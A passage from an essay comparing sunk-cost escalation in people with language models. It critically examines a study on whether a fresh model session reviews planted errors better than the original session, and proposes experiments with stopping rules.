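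The third experiment used 33 economics students, who should have known to ignore sunk costs. Those who had just written about working with others invested more in a stranger's failing choice than those who had written about working alone. They also felt worse about themselves after seeing the results, as if the failure were partly their own. But the samples were small, and no one in these experiments had made the original choice, so we can't tell whether a sympathetic successor escalates as much as the original decision-maker.

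Gunia and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders. This has a drawback, since players in the poker experiments were more likely to abandon a good hand when they hadn't made the previous investment themselves.

### Reviewing a model's work in a fresh session

Like an outsider, a fresh session of the same model has no record of the earlier conversation. But it has the same weights and therefore the same tendencies, so it is as similar to its predecessor as a successor can be.

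In *Cross-Context Review*, Song Tae-Eun tested whether a fresh session is better at finding mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten computer functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. For example, one function for counting working days included Saturdays. The model then reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions.

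F1 combines the share of planted errors that a reviewer finds with the share of its findings that match planted errors. For example, if a paper has five planted errors and a reviewer lists four problems, two of which match, the reviewer has found 40% of the errors and 50% of its findings are correct, so its F1 is 44%. The table gives the averages from the corrected version of the paper.

| Reviewer | What it could see | Planted errors found | Findings that matched | F1 |
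|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| New session with the request | The work and the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

Every reviewer missed most of the planted errors. The scoring may be too harsh, though, because it counts any other genuine problem a reviewer reports as a false alarm.

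### The excluded run and what remains

The first version of the paper reported that a fresh session beat all three alternatives. Song later rechecked the records and found that one of the three runs of the single self-review was unreliable. In that run, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so Song could not confirm that they were the model's unedited output.

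That run had an F1 of 19.4%, compared with 25.7% and 28.6% in the other two. Including it lowers the self-review average to 24.5% and makes the fresh session's lead statistically significant (p = 0.043). Excluding it leaves a lead of 1.5 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.26). Song didn't keep the model's raw output from any run, so the remaining runs are unverified too.

The fresh session still beat the second review in the same session, by an average of 6.9 points (p = 0.004). But almost 90% of that lead comes from the first run, where the fresh session scored 37.2% and the second review scored 18.7%. The scores were 25.0% and 22.5% in the second run, and 23.7% and 23.9% in the third. Without the first run, the fresh session leads by only about one point. The significance test measures whether the result holds across the 30 pieces of work, so it provides little evidence about whether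 the result would hold in new runs.

Song suggests that a second review in the same session adds noise, but second reviews listed about as many problems as single reviews did, an average of 5.5 compared with 5.6. The model could see its first review, so it may have avoided repeating errors it had already reported. If so, and if the scoring covered only the second list, the low score would understate what the two reviews found together.

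The conditions also differed in language, with the model reviewing in Korean when it continued the original session and in English when it started a new one. It may review better in English, but the scoring compared keywords with error descriptions in Korean, which may have lowered the scores of English reviews.

Song also had fresh sessions review the paper itself. One found 15 errors, and a later one found that 7 of the 15 references had wrong or invented author names. This suggests two fresh reviewers can notice different things. Even so, the first published version claimed that the fresh session had ranked first in every run, when it had ranked first in only one.

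For escalation, the larger limitation is that finding planted errors in a document differs from abandoning a decision. A fair test would have the model make a choice, receive bad news about it and then decide whether to continue, either in the same session or in a new one.

### What each remedy removes

The remedies differ in how much of the earlier choice they take away.

| What it removes | With people | With a model | Main cost |
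|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier answer | Not possible | Blank it out and ask again | A correct answer disappears too |
| Its authorship | A successor takes over | Attribute the answer to another model | The model may ignore useful work |
| The reasoning behind it | The successor gets the decision without the case for it | Keep the conclusion and delete the working | Nobody can check how the answer arose |
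| The whole history | An outsider gets only the facts | Start a new session | The reviewer may not know about important constraints |

Comparing these remedies on the same task would reveal more than testing any one alone. If attributing the answer to another model works as well as starting again, the model probably kept the answer because it was presented as its own. If only deleting the answer and its reasoning helps, the model was probably continuing the text as usual. An error that survives a new session with a neutral account of the facts probably comes from the weights. Two other remedies, adding "Wait" and training on corrections, remove nothing from the context.

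Song's four conditions can't separate the effects of authorship, reasoning and history, because a fresh session removes all three at once. The new session with the original request comes closest to isolating one of them. It scored 4.8 points lower than the session that saw only the work, which might mean that knowing the request makes a reviewer more forgiving, but the difference might also be due to chance (p = 0.057).

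Song estimates that a fresh review uses about 5,000 tokens, compared with more than 50,000 in a typical working session. However, the fresh reviewer lacks information from the original session. Fresh sessions found 13% of the errors that concerned whether the work suited its setting, compared with 18% for a single self-review. Song did not test that difference statistically, but we would expect a newcomer to miss such errors. If the bakery owner uploads only the loan application, a fresh assistant can check the sums but will have no information about the building's single-phase electricity supply.

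### Asking a model to doubt itself

A user could also keep the history and ask the model to question its answer. *Cross-Context Review* cites 2025 work by Qingjie Zhang and colleagues in which self-correction sometimes turned right answers into wrong ones.

Whether the request helps overall depends on how accurate the model already was. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and doubt leads it to change 10% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, it loses eight correct answers and gains at most six. To break even, it would have to fix wrong answers at four times the rate at which it drops right ones. A model that starts at 95% accuracy would have to fix them at 19 times that rate. General doubt therefore becomes a worse remedy as models improve, unless they also get better at telling which of their answers are wrong.

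A stopping rule is more selective because it specifies the evidence that should change the decision. Before the assistant recommends an oven, the bakery owner could write a rule telling it to switch to the $11,000 gas oven if the electric one would cost more than that in total. An experimenter could compare this rule with one the assistant writes itself and with no rule. If models resemble the executives in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, the assistant's own rule should help less than the owner's. If only the rule's presence in the context matters, two rules with the same wording should work equally well, whoever wrote them.

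The experiment would need a case where the assistant should keep its plan. If the upgrade cost $1,000 instead of $8,000, the electric oven would still be cheaper than gas, and an assistant that dropped it would be making the opposite mistake.
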